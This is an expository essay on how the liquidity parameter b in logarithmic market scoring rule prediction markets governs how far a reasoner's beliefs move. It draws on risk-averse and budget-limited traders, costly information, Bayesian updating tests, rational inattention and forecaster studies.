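If each such source trades once and ignores what the others have done, the final belief is the last source's. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, point out that this hardly counts as combining beliefs. To combine them, sources must treat the current price as evidence. In one of their models, every source sees a sample of the same size and knows how many others have already traded. Suppose the question is whether the next item off a production line will be faulty. The operator opens at 10%, and the sources give that opening price the same weight as one sample. The first source finds 4 faulty items in 100 and moves the price to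 7%, the average of 10 and 4. The second finds 1 in 100 and moves it to 5%, the average of all three figures. After ten sources, the starting belief has a weight of one eleventh, whatever the value of b.

Those sources report honestly whenever their turn comes. A source that expects to trade again may do better by hiding what it knows for a while, or even by bluffing. In the model in Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012), each source knows part of the truth, and together they know enough to settle the question. They share the same prior probabilities and take turns trading, infinitely many times, before a deadline. Ostrovsky proved that, for a large class of questions, the price still converges to the true value as the deadline approaches. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no source could gain by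 changing only its own. The theorem covers every strictly proper scoring rule and every starting price, and therefore every b and every starting belief.

The theorem requires the question to be "separable". A question is not separable if, for some prior probabilities, every source would expect the same value whatever it had privately learned, even though the true value is still uncertain. For example, suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so the price stays at 50% and neither person learns anything from the other, even though they could settle the question by talking. The question of whether both coins landed heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails knows the answer is no, and anyone who sees heads raises their probability, so an honest trade reveals which side they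 saw.

Ostrovsky's proof uses a hypothetical onlooker who sees every trade and knows every source's strategy. Her probabilities must eventually settle, because they stay between 0 and 1 and she can never predict which way they will move next. Suppose they settle while she is still unsure of the answer. If the question is separable, at least one source could then use its private information to trade at an expected profit, and this profit does not shrink to zero in later rounds. A source that repeatedly passes up such a profit isn't following its best strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

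With the two coins, raising b has no effect as long as each person knows only their own coin. It can help if one of them can pay to look at the other coin. A look is worth b·ln 2 to a risk-neutral person. If it costs $5, nobody looks when b is $7, and the belief stays at 50%. When b is $8, a look is worth $5.55, so somebody looks and the belief goes to 0% or 100%.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, extend Ostrovsky's theorem to sources that can buy information before each trade. Buying information can break the deadlock even though it tells one source what another already knows. They find that as information gets cheaper, a question can switch abruptly from one on which sources may fail to pool what they know to one on which they always succeed. For a source that is indifferent to risk, doubling b has the same effect on what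 it buys as halving every cost, so raising b can trigger the same switch. In their model, pooling can still fail on some questions, including the coin question, however cheap information gets. If both people already think a match is nearly certain, another signal is worth less than it costs, and the price can stick just short of the truth.

All these results assume that sources hold precise probabilities. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2023) study sources who have imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision. Such sources can fail to pool their information even on separable questions, and the operator's starting price then affects how much of it they pool. A laboratory experiment with prediction markets confirmed both findings.

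### Cautious sources

A source that dislikes risk stops before the price reaches its belief. How far short it stops depends on b.

The source's risk aversion is a, which Liu and Saona call θ. Abernethy and colleagues assume exponential utility, under which a source's attitude to a bet doesn't depend on how rich it is. A source that holds s more "yes" shares than "no" shares will be s dollars richer if the claim is true than if it is false. An extra dollar is then worth less to it if the claim is true, by a factor of exp(−a·s). It therefore trades as if the log-odds of its belief were lower by a·s, and it stops buying when this reduced figure matches the log-odds of the price.

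Let ℓᵢ be the log-odds of source i's belief, ℓ₀ those of the starting belief and ℓ those of the final price. At the final price, source i is content to hold (ℓᵢ − ℓ)/aᵢ "yes" shares. All the sources together must hold b(ℓ − ℓ₀), since that is how many shares it takes to move the price from its start. Setting the total of the individual holdings equal to this number and solving for ℓ gives

ℓ = (bℓ₀ + Σℓᵢ/aᵢ) / (b + Σ1/aᵢ).

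Abernethy and colleagues obtained this result for a wider family of markets, with b equal to 1. The final log-odds are a weighted average in which each source has weight 1/aᵢ, its risk tolerance, and the starting belief has weight b. An operator who raises b is in effect adding copies of the starting belief to the average.

Suppose ten sources all believe 80%, each has a = 0.1, and the question starts at 50%. The sources' weights add up to 100.

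| b | Weight of the starting belief | Final belief | Shares each source holds | Combined stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 9% | 77.9% | 1.3 | $8.17 |
| $100 | 50% | 66.7% | 6.9 | $40.55 |
| $1,000 | 91% | 53.1% | 12.6 | $65.00 |

As b rises, the sources risk more in total but move the belief less. In this case a high b makes the reasoner obstinate in the usual sense, since all ten sources put the probability at 80% but the reasoner ends at 53.1%.

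The formula describes a market in which sources keep coming back until nobody wants to trade. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, prove that with exponential utility the final price doesn't depend on the order in which the sources arrive, as long as they all keep returning. If a source's tolerance for risk grows with its wealth, the order can affect the final price, though the effect fades as the number of sources grows.

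If each source trades only once, with b = $100, the belief ends up at 70.1%, above the 66.7% in the table. Each of the ten sources moves the log-odds one eleventh of the way to its own belief. The first source bought 12.6 shares at a low price but wants to hold only 5.3 at 70.1%, so it would sell some if it traded again. Real traders may never do so. *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* (Hassoun, 2026) examined 5.2 million trades on Polymarket and found that in 74.7% of cases a trader who entered a market traded there exactly once.

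The tendency to stop short does not depend on exponential utility. In *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*, Karimi and Dimitrov assume only that the operator knows bounds on sources' attitudes to risk. They show that a source that isn't indifferent to risk reports its exact belief only if the price already matches that belief. Among logarithmic rules, a larger b widens the gap between belief and report, but a very low b makes the price swing widely on small trades. They therefore suggest choosing the largest b that keeps the gap at a level the operator can tolerate.

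### Sources with little money

A source that is indifferent to risk but short of money also stops early, because a fixed stake moves the price less as b rises. But Karimi and Dimitrov cite a 2016 paper by Sethi and Vaughan, who found that when traders are cautious and have limited budgets, the price is still a good approximation of their combined belief. Yu and colleagues cite another result for yes-or-no questions, that the price converges to the median trader's belief when traders are indifferent to risk but have limited budgets.

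Shortage of money can also be temporary. Abernethy and colleagues follow sources through a series of markets, with each source carrying its winnings and losses forward. A source that can afford only a fraction of the full move buys that fraction of the shares, which leaves it some money even if it loses. With $10 and b at $100, a source that wants to move the belief from 50% to 80% buys about 15 shares for $7.85 and moves it to 53.8%. It starts the next market with $17.28 if the claim is true and $2.15 if it is false. A source with the right beliefs expects its budget to grow each time, and Abernethy and colleagues conclude that it will eventually be able to move the price as far as it wants. However, they calculate the expected growth from the source's own beliefs, so an overconfident source also expects to get richer but may lose its money.

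This growth in budgets weakens Sudhir's prediction that sources' budgets will often be too small to move a valued belief far. If a mind has asked many questions of similar importance, its reliable sources should have gained enough influence to move its beliefs fully. Small budgets are most likely to matter when the sources are new, or when a question is far more important than the ones they built their reputations on.

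### When a higher b moves the belief further

The sources so far arrived with their beliefs already formed. If sources must first pay for evidence, b also determines whether they have anything to report.

This example has a single source that is indifferent to risk, can lose at most $10 in the market, and can buy a signal with 80% accuracy for $5. The question starts at 50%. In the last column, we assume that the signal supports the claim if the source buys it.

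| b | Expected trading profit with the signal | Does the source buy it? | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.93 | No | 50% |
| $100 | $5.27 | Yes | 54.8% |
| $1,000 | $5.92 | Yes | 50.5% |

As b rises from $10, the belief stays at 50% until b passes about $70. The source then starts buying the signal, and the belief jumps to its maximum of 56.6%. Further increases in b bring it back towards 50%, because the same $10 moves the belief less in a larger market. Someone who sees only that the belief hasn't moved therefore can't tell whether the operator set b too high or too low.

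The belief gets no further than 56.6% because the source can't lose much money. If it could lose $50, it would buy the signal once b passed $26 and could move the belief to 80% at any b up to about $55. A source that could lose less than $23.77 could never do this, because at any b high enough to make the signal worth buying, it couldn't afford to move the belief that far. Raising b doesn't always get a poor source to buy the signal, either. With $10 to lose, the source's expected trading profit stays below $6 however large b is, since at best it is betting $10 at even odds with an 80% chance of winning, so it would never buy a signal that cost $6.50.

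Caution has a similar effect. A source with plenty of money but with a = 0.01 needs a b of about $33 before it will run the $5 test. At that b it takes the belief only to 73.9%, and at b = $100 only to 66.7%. An operator who followed Karimi and Dimitrov's advice and wanted the report to be within five percentage points of the source's belief would have to keep b below about $26, which is too low for the source to run the test.

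The b needed to attract research also depends on the starting belief. If a source is indifferent to risk and has enough money, a b of about $26 is enough to attract the $5 test when the reasoner starts at 50%. At 99%, the test removes much less uncertainty, and the b needed rises to about $609. A reasoner can therefore stay at 99% because it pays too little for anyone to check. This means a lack of interest in a question can keep a belief from changing, whereas Sudhir argues that a belief that changes easily shows a lack of interest.

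When there are many cautious sources, raising b can attract enough of them to exactly cancel the extra weight it gives the starting belief. The ten sources described earlier take the belief to 66.7% when b is $100. If raising b to $200 attracts ten more like them, the sources' combined weight doubles along with the starting belief's, and the belief still ends at 66.7%. Each source's share of the total weight falls from 5% to 2.5%, as Sudhir predicts, but his prediction about individual sources is little help in working out how far a valued belief will move in total.

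### The three parts of a forecast's error

An operator who wants an accurate forecast has to weigh the pull of the starting belief against the time the price takes to settle. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, work out this trade-off for cautious sources with exponential utility. They split the difference between the true probability and the current price into three parts:

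- Sampling error comes from the sources themselves, who are few in number and have only noisy estimates of the truth. It is the gap between the true probability and the price the sources would reach if they traded only with each other.
- Market-maker bias is the gap between that price and the one at which trading with the operator finally settles.
- Convergence error is the gap between the settled price and the price now.

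The sampling error doesn't depend on b. If the sources' errors are independent, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of sources. Dudík and colleagues don't address the case where the sources share a mistake, which could happen if they had all read the same report.

The bias is proportional to b when b is small. If the ten sources at 80% traded only among themselves, the price would be 80%. The market settles 0.22 percentage points below that when b is $1 and 0.44 points below when b is $2. At larger values the bias grows more slowly, because the belief can't end up further from 80% than it started. It is 2.1 points at $10 and 13.3 at $100. To keep the bias constant as more sources arrive, Dudík and colleagues recommend raising b in proportion to Σ1/aᵢ, a sum they compare to the total cash the sources are willing to spend.

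The convergence error shrinks with every trade, but more slowly when b is low. Dudík and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen source trades in each round. Once the price is near its final value, each trade multiplies the expected squared error by 1 − Θ(b), where Θ(b) is roughly proportional to b when b is small. If all N sources have the same risk aversion a, this factor is about 1 − 2ab/N for the logarithmic rule. For the ten sources above, each trade removes about 2% of the squared error when b is $1 and about 4% when b is $2.

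The price takes longer to settle when b is low, even though each trade moves it further. Suppose there are two sources, one believing 80% and the other 20%, both with a = 0.1, and the question starts at 50%. They will settle at 50%, where one holds about 13.9 "yes" shares and the other 13.9 "no" shares. With b at $1, the first source moves the price to 77.9% but buys only 1.3 shares. The second moves it down to 24.1% with 2.4 shares. The first still holds few shares, so it pushes the price back up to 73.9%. The two need 38 trades to bring the price within one percentage point of 50%. With b at $10, each trade involves more shares and the price goes to 66.7%, 41.4%, 54.3% and 47.8%. It is within a point of 50% after six trades. A low b lets each source move the price a long way before it has taken on much risk, so each still has reason to reverse the other's last trade.

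Dudík and colleagues simulated ten sources with a = 1 trading on a question with five possible answers, one of which had a true probability of 92%. They varied b from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over 20 random orders of trading. When they stopped the market after 100 trades, a relatively large b gave the smallest combined bias and convergence error. The best b was smaller with up to 1,000 trades. The combined error approached zero with enough trades and a small b. Their formula for the bias, which they proved only for very small b, remained fairly accurate at moderate values.

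They also compared the logarithmic market with a set of separate yes-or-no markets, one for each answer, whose prices need not add up to 1. When they set b in each design so that the biases matched, the separate markets needed between half and twice as many trades as the logarithmic market to reach the same accuracy. Making the prices add up to 1 improved accuracy only a little, but it reduced the operator's maximum loss.

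A later set of simulations, *Optimizing the liquidity parameter of logarithmic market scoring rules prediction markets* (2018), measured how long the price takes to reach the true value. For any given number of traders, an intermediate b was fastest. This fits the work of Dudík and colleagues, because a high b slows the price's move away from its starting point and a low b keeps the price swinging.

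A reasoner who must decide soon therefore has a reason to accept more resistance than one who can wait. But Dudík and colleagues take the set of sources and their beliefs as given. If a low b also discourages research, an operator who lowers b to reduce the bias will lose information, and the decomposition leaves out that loss.

### b as the inverse of a learning rate

Each "yes" share that a source buys in the logarithmic market moves the log-odds of the price by exactly 1/b. In machine learning, an algorithm's learning rate sets how far it shifts in response to each new piece of data. Chen and Vaughan's *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets via No-Regret Learning* (2010) connects 1/b to the learning rate. One standard learning algorithm gives each option a weight proportional to the exponential of its score times the learning rate. The logarithmic market's price formula is the same,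 with shares sold as the score and 1/b as the learning rate.

How fast a price approaches a source's belief depends on the source's caution, a, as well as on b. A source with exponential utility and no shares closes a fraction 1/(1 + ab) of the gap in log-odds. Hassoun combines a and b into κ = 1/(ab), the source's risk tolerance divided by b, and treats κ as the fraction of the gap that each trade closes. The price would then reach the belief at κ = 1 and overshoot it at higher values. This is an approximation for small trades, and it ignores the rise in price while the source is buying. The exact fraction is κ/(1 + κ). The two fractions nearly agree at κ = 0.1, where they are 10% and 9.1%, but under the exact formula the price moves only halfway at κ = 1 and never overshoots.

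Hassoun estimated κ from the way prices on Polymarket moved over short periods, and compared it with the accuracy of the price at the end of each period. He measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. He sorted about 32,000 periods into five groups by their estimated κ:

| Average κ in the group | Average Brier score |
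|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.1860 |
| 0.97 | 0.1813 |
| 1.12 | 0.1888 |
| 1.64 | 0.1971 |
| 2.83 | 0.1987 |

Forecasts were most accurate when κ was close to 1, which Hassoun interprets as a balance between prices that adjust too slowly to news and prices that move too much in response to individual trades. The evidence that prices can move too much is stronger. The standard error of each average is about 0.0025, so the difference between the best group and the most responsive one is far larger than chance would explain, even if the periods were only roughly independent. The difference between the best group and the least responsive one is 0.0047, less than one and a half times its own standard error.

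An operator can't use these estimates to choose b. Hassoun notes that a price may move slowly because the market resists or because traders' beliefs are changing slowly, and prices alone don't show which. An estimated κ above 1 also can't measure risk tolerance divided by b, as he intends, because a cautious source in a logarithmic market never overshoots its own belief. Polymarket may not have a b to estimate. Hassoun treats it as an automated market maker and calculates that it takes one side of about 70% of the volume, but Wang and Yu describe it as an order book, and another chapter of Hassoun's thesis infers traders' beliefs from Polymarket's order books.

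## Checking the resistance against Bayesian updating

The ten cautious sources who all believed 80% moved the price less when b was higher, and nothing in Bayes's rule explains the difference. In its odds form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are p/(1 − p), and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Neither term on the right depends on how much the doctor cares about her patient. The most serious objection to Sudhir's claim is that resistance would make her read the same test result differently because she cares more.

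### What under-updating costs

I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 shows what she would lose. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Good compares a reasoner who acts now with one who first makes a free observation. The first must settle on a single action, the one with the highest expected utility averaged over everything the observation might have shown. The second can choose the best action for each result. Since it could still choose the same action every time, it can't expect to do worse:

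Σ P(e)·max EU(a|e) ≥ max Σ P(e)·EU(a|e).

Here e runs over the possible results, EU(a|e) is the expected utility of action a given result e, and each maximum is over the available actions. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best for every result.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates this with a race between two horses, A and B, which seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so the bettor should not bet. But A has a 75% chance of winning if it rains, and B has a 75% chance if the sun shines. If she hears an accurate weather forecast first, she can back the likelier horse and expect to make 25 cents.

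Suppose she deliberately counts the forecast at half strength in log-odds. Her probability for the favoured horse rises to 63.4% instead of 75%. She needs more than 66.7% to bet, so she doesn't bet and loses the whole value of the forecast. If the bets were a thousand times larger, the same caution would cost her $250. So a reasoner who underweights evidence most on the questions that matter most does so where the loss is largest.

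The loss is usually partial when the reasoner uses its belief in many decisions. Under the logarithmic rule, a reasoner who starts at 50% and counts the 80% test at half strength reports 66.7% after a positive result. On average, its score improves 77% as much as it would with the full update.

Good argued that consulting one's own record is also an observation. If it takes almost no effort, his theorem applies to it too. This was his answer to the objection that the theorem only gives a reason to collect new evidence, and that a reasoner could still discount the evidence it already has.

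Good's proof assumes that the reasoner maximises expected utility, that the observation is free, and that learning changes neither the available actions nor the value of their outcomes. It also assumes that the reasoner is certain it will update by Bayes's rule. Neth rejects this assumption. People know they sometimes misread evidence, and a reasoner who takes this into account can be right to refuse free information. In the horse race, the bettor should refuse the forecast if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that it will lead her to back the wrong horse.

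Neth also imagines a charming stranger at the track who offers a tip. Suppose his tips are right 60% of the time. A Bayesian would listen and not bet. Someone charmed into treating the tip as 80% reliable would bet, with an expected loss of 20 cents. On a yes-or-no question, overshooting the Bayesian answer can lead to a worse choice, in expectation, than ignoring the evidence, whereas stopping partway to it can at worst waste the evidence. A reasoner who doesn't know how strong the evidence is, or who expects to overreact to it, therefore has a reason to update less. This reason grows with the value of the question only if the reasoner is more likely to overreact when it cares about the answer.

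### The price and the belief

The objection applies to a reasoner who takes the market price as its belief, but an operator doesn't have to. Tetlock and Hahn's farmer plants as if the price had moved twice as far as it did, because she knows how the expert trades.

An LMSR operator who knows b and a source's caution can also recover the source's belief from the price. Suppose a question starts at 20%, b is $100, and a cautious source with a = 0.01 runs the 80% test. A positive result raises the source's own belief to 50%, but the source closes only half of the gap in log-odds and leaves the price at 33.3%. The operator can double the movement in log-odds to recover the 50%. If b is $300, the source closes only a quarter of the gap and leaves the price at 26.1%, so the operator multiplies the movement by four and again gets 50%. The operator therefore gives the evidence exactly the weight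 that Bayes's rule requires in both markets, even though the source faces more resistance in the larger one.

The correction's accuracy depends on how well the operator knows the source. If a is really 0.02 and b is $100, the price reaches 28.4%, and an operator who doubles the movement ends at 38.6%.

If the source's budget is small, the operator can also lose information it can't recover. Suppose a risk-neutral source has $10 to lose on a question that starts at 50%. It has run either the 80% test or one that is right 60% of the time, and the operator thinks the two are equally likely. With b at $100, a source with a positive result from either test spends its $10 and moves the price to 54.8%. The operator can't tell which test the source ran, so it should believe 70%, the average of the two. With b at $10, the source could afford to move the price all the way to its own belief, 60% or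 80%. The operator updates correctly in both markets, but it learns less in the one with more resistance.

This solution is harder to use in Sudhir's picture of the mind, because there the price is the belief, and nothing outside the market corrects it. Another source would have to notice that the price had moved too little and push it further. That source would profit, but it would need enough money and risk tolerance, and a shortage of these is what held the price back. Some automated market makers instead draw inferences from trades when they set the next price. So a mind can combine high stakes for its sources with Bayesian updating if it has some way to correct for prices that move too little. Without one, high resistance can leave it with the wrong belief.

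### A test for too much or too little movement

Outsiders rarely know the correct likelihoods, but they can still check whether someone's beliefs move too much or too little over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a probability p moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the source of the evidence.

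The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

On average, a Bayesian's next belief equals her present one, so the right-hand side averages zero. Beliefs tend to drift towards 50% if the average is positive and away from 50% if it is negative.

Augenblick and Rabin give an example in which the probability starts at 20% and a signal is right 80% of the time, so the signal is positive 32% of the time. The table shows three people who see the same signal but weight it differently in log-odds.

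| Weight on the signal | Belief after a negative | Belief after a positive | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Correct | 5.9% | 50% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Double | 1.5% | 80% | 0.138 | 0.098 |

The person who underweights the signal moves about half as much as the fall in her uncertainty warrants, and the person who overweights it moves about 40% too much. The first row also describes the market price in the earlier example, where a cautious source closed half the gap when b was $100. An outsider who saw only such prices would conclude that the market underreacts.

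The test can't detect an error in the first update from 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero there, although later updates may reveal it. It can detect someone who discounts a signal, but not someone who ignores it altogether, because her beliefs match those of a Bayesian who never received it.

Overreaction is also easier to prove than resistance from a single history of beliefs. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, her total movement will exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time. There is no similar lower limit. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who starts with a 50% chance of winning and will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he makes none, a Bayesian observer's belief rises to 100% in tiny steps, with almost no movement as the test measures it, so she may look stubborn every day even though she is updating correctly.

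Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their falls in uncertainty justified. Errors in recording beliefs could explain this only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Excess movement was also a stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

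A baseball website's algorithm for predicting the winner during a game changed its predictions about 7% too little. Once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about the right amount on average, though they moved too much early in events and too little later.

On these figures, people might benefit from a little more resistance. But beliefs can also move too much because people lose some of what they learned from old evidence. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, simulated people saw twenty signals, each right 75% of the time. Those who gave every signal 15% too much weight moved 16% too much. Those who weighted the signals correctly but kept only 95% of their previous log-odds at each step moved 14% too much. The second group needs to retain more of the old evidence. If they discounted new evidence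 instead, they would still lose old evidence and would also give new evidence too little weight.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). A uniform discount, such as halving the weight of all evidence, would partly correct the overreaction but worsen the underreaction.

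### Why higher stakes can produce larger updates

Rational inattention, a well-developed theory in economics, predicts the opposite of Sudhir's claim. In this theory, people can't process all the information around them, so they choose what to attend to and how closely. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) modelled this limit as a communication channel of finite capacity between what a person observes and what she does. Later models usually subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the person's payoff for every nat of information she takes in. She then updates by Bayes's rule on what she has learned.

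Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this problem for a choice among a fixed set of actions. Their solution is simple for the doctor, who starts at 50% and gains or loses a sum v by treating. She should gather just enough information to treat an ill patient with probability

exp(v/λ) / (exp(v/λ) + 1).

After evidence that leads her to treat, her probability that the patient is ill has the same value. If a nat of information costs her $500 in time and effort, that probability is 73.1% when v is $500, 88.1% when v is $1,000 and 98.2% when v is $2,000. When the evidence points the other way, her probability falls by as much as it would otherwise have risen. Matějka and McKay note that multiplying all the payoffs by some number changes her behaviour in the same way as dividing the cost of information by that number. With more at stake, she gathers more information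 and so has more reason to change her mind.

The same pattern holds when the answer is a quantity rather than a yes or no. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, consider a manager who sets a price without knowing market conditions exactly. Her loss is r times the square of her pricing error. If σ² is the variance of her initial uncertainty about the ideal price, the weight she gives to what she learns is

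1 − λ/(2rσ²),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the weight is 50%. Doubling r raises it to 75%, and halving r lowers it to zero. At that point she gathers no information, and her estimate doesn't move at all. So in this model, lack of interest produces a belief that nothing changes. Greater initial uncertainty also increases the weight, whereas in Tetlock and Hahn's market it gave the farmer no reason to provide more liquidity.

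The manager has obtained a more precise signal, and Bayes's rule gives such a signal more weight, so the higher weight is not a bias towards new evidence. Maćkowiak and colleagues state that most models of costly information share this effect of stakes. They consider rational inattention best suited to repeated decisions for which plenty of information is available, and less suited to sudden, one-off choices. They also report that its predictions of how hard people find perceptual tasks, such as telling 49 balls from 51, can be wrong, but that many of its qualitative predictions still hold under a different measure of cost.

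Sudhir's reasoner also gets more information when it cares more, since it offers a higher price per nat. The two models differ in who bears the risk of being wrong. The inattentive doctor reads the evidence herself, knows how precise it is, and updates her belief without anyone having to stake money on it. In the market, her belief moves only if a source can and will cover a possible loss, which grows with b.

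If the sources are rich and indifferent to risk, this difference doesn't affect where the belief ends up. When b is higher, they buy more research and the belief moves further, as rational inattention predicts. The predictions conflict only when sources are poor or cautious. The source with $10 to lose showed both effects. It didn't buy the signal until b reached about $70, and as b rose above that, it could move the belief less and less. Sudhir's prediction describes what happens above $70 but leaves out how caring more makes the belief move.

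### Unreliable sources

Sudhir's defenders have a good reply to the objection from Bayes's rule. Sources may be careless, dishonest or selective, and important questions may attract worse ones. People have more reason to mislead a minister about a war than about the date of a meeting.

Suppose a source wants the reasoner to believe a claim that starts at 50%. It runs the 80% test one or more times and reports a positive result if at least one test was positive. If it ran the test once, the reasoner should move to 80%. If it ran it twice, the report is 96% likely when the claim is true and 36% likely when it is false, so the reasoner should move to 72.7%. With five tests the reasoner should move to 59.8%, and with ten to 52.8%. If sources run more tests when the question matters more, the reasoner should move less on important questions.

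But this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Selection changes how probable the report is under each hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio already accounts for that. The reasoner's own interest in the question adds nothing. A report from a laboratory that had no stake in the answer, ran the test once, and would have published either result should still move the belief to 80%. A single b applies the same resistance to the laboratory's report as to the advocate's. Selection can also justify a larger update. If the reasoner knows that the advocate ran two tests and hears nothing from it, both must have been negative, and the belief should fall to 5.9%.

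A reasoner often doesn't know how many tests a source ran, but the source's stake can partly make up for this. If a source is indifferent to risk, has no interest outside the market, and pushes the price from 50% to 80%, it must believe the probability is at least 66.1%, or it would expect to lose money. The operator can learn this without examining the source's methods. This minimum is the same at every b, so demanding a larger stake reveals more only about sources who stand to gain something outside the market.

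### Motivated reasoning

ChristianKl, the reader who objected to Sudhir's post, argued that obstinacy makes people more prone to motivated reasoning. In *On the value of changing your mind*, Shields uses a definition from psychology in which motivated reasoners selectively sample and criticise evidence to reinforce what they want to believe. They often don't notice they are doing it.

An LMSR applies the same resistance to every source, whatever the reasoner hopes is true. A person who resolves to be harder to persuade may resist less evenly. Suppose she starts at 50% on a claim she hopes is true, and counts evidence for it in full but evidence against it at half strength. If she sees ten results for the claim and ten against it, each favoring its side by a likelihood ratio of four, she ends at 99.9%. Had she counted all the evidence at half strength, she would still be at 50%, which is the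 correct answer. The objection is therefore strongest against resistance as advice to people, who have to judge for themselves when they are resisting.

Research on wages gives some idea of how people update on questions they care about. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the movement test to a nationally representative survey of people's wage expectations. Average movement was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty, when under Bayesian updating it should have been 100%. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. People also updated more when a wage offer was higher than they had expected.

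These people changed their beliefs easily but still favoured good news, so easily moved beliefs can be biased too. The finding counts against the idea that people naturally resist changing their minds on questions that matter to them. We can't tell from it whether caring about wages caused the excess movement. The excess among the volunteer forecasters was much smaller, at 20%, but they were different people answering different kinds of question. A better comparison would give the same people equally strong evidence on questions they valued differently.

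A company's publicist can give arguments and cite evidence without caring about the truth, and so can a person who is deceiving himself. Shields argues that the best sign that someone cares about the truth is that they change their mind in response to evidence when doing so is likely to hurt them. One of his examples is the biologist Daniel Bolnick, who asked a journal to retract a striking result he had published after he discovered that it came from faulty code.

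Shields thinks changing one's mind can be a sign of caring, whereas Sudhir treats changing it easily as a sign of lost interest. The two views are compatible because different parties bear the consequences. Sudhir's source risks losing influence if its advice is wrong. Bolnick himself bore the consequences of changing his mind, and the evidence against his result was overwhelming. Even a market with a very high b would have moved if a source could prove the error and afford the stake. Shields adds that nobody deserves praise for picking up and dropping views arbitrarily.

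### Forecasters who update in small steps

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the most direct evidence on good updating. It examines how forecasters of differing skill balance the risks of overreacting and underreacting. Accurate forecasters tended to update often and in small steps. A habit of small updates was also an early sign that a forecaster would be accurate, and forecasters who tended to revise their beliefs rather than confirm them improved more over time.

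Both sides can find support in this. The small steps resemble prices in a market with a high b, where no single source moves the belief far. The frequency of the updates, and the improvement among people who revised rather than confirmed, fit Yudkowsky's advice to yield to evidence at once. But small steps don't show that a forecaster ended up closer to where she started. Thirty steps of one percentage point can take a belief from 50% to 80%, and so can one jump. Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement is 0.09 for the jump and 0.003 for the thirty steps combined.

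Frequent updating could also produce small steps without any resistance. A forecaster who reads the news every day receives it in smaller pieces than one who reads it every month, and Bayes's rule prescribes a smaller change for each piece. The observer of the gaffe-prone politician moves in tiny steps for this reason. If this explanation is right, the accurate forecasters were people who paid more attention, as we would expect under rational inattention if they valued the answer.

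In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training in prediction. The trained group then updated more often and in smaller steps than the control group, and its forecasts were more accurate. Since the assignment was random, the training probably caused both changes. But it may have improved accuracy in some way other than through smaller steps, and the steps may have been smaller only because the forecasters returned to each question more often.

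## Raising or lowering resistance as evidence accumulates

Every LMSR described so far keeps the same b from the first trade to the last, however much its sources have learned in between. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events, had trouble with this in its prediction markets. According to a participant's account in Bayesian Investor's *Automated Market Makers and Liquidity* (2013), the automated market maker provided so much liquidity in the first year that traders made a lot of money by pushing prices from their opening values towards an obvious consensus. The next year it provided less, and prices soon reached a crude estimate of traders' beliefs, but then nobody had much incentive to refine it.

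No fixed b solves both problems. Suppose a market opens at 50% on an event that everyone thinks is about 90% likely, and careful research would raise that estimate to 93%. With b at $100, the trader who moves the price to 90% expects to earn $36.81, and the one who then does the research and moves it to 93% expects to earn 55 cents. Raising the reward for the research to $5 would take a b of about $905, and the first move would then earn $333. An operator who knows the consensus can avoid paying so much for the first move by opening at 90%, and one who doesn't might start with a low b and raise it later.

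### Weight of evidence

Under Bayes's rule, some beliefs are already harder to move than others. Suppose a reasoner knows nothing about a coin and treats every possible chance of heads as equally likely. Its probability that the next toss will be heads is 50% after one head and one tail, and also after 100 of each. One more head raises that probability to 60% in the first case but only to 50.2% in the second. Ten more heads in a row, instead of one, would raise it to 85.7% and 52.4%, respectively.

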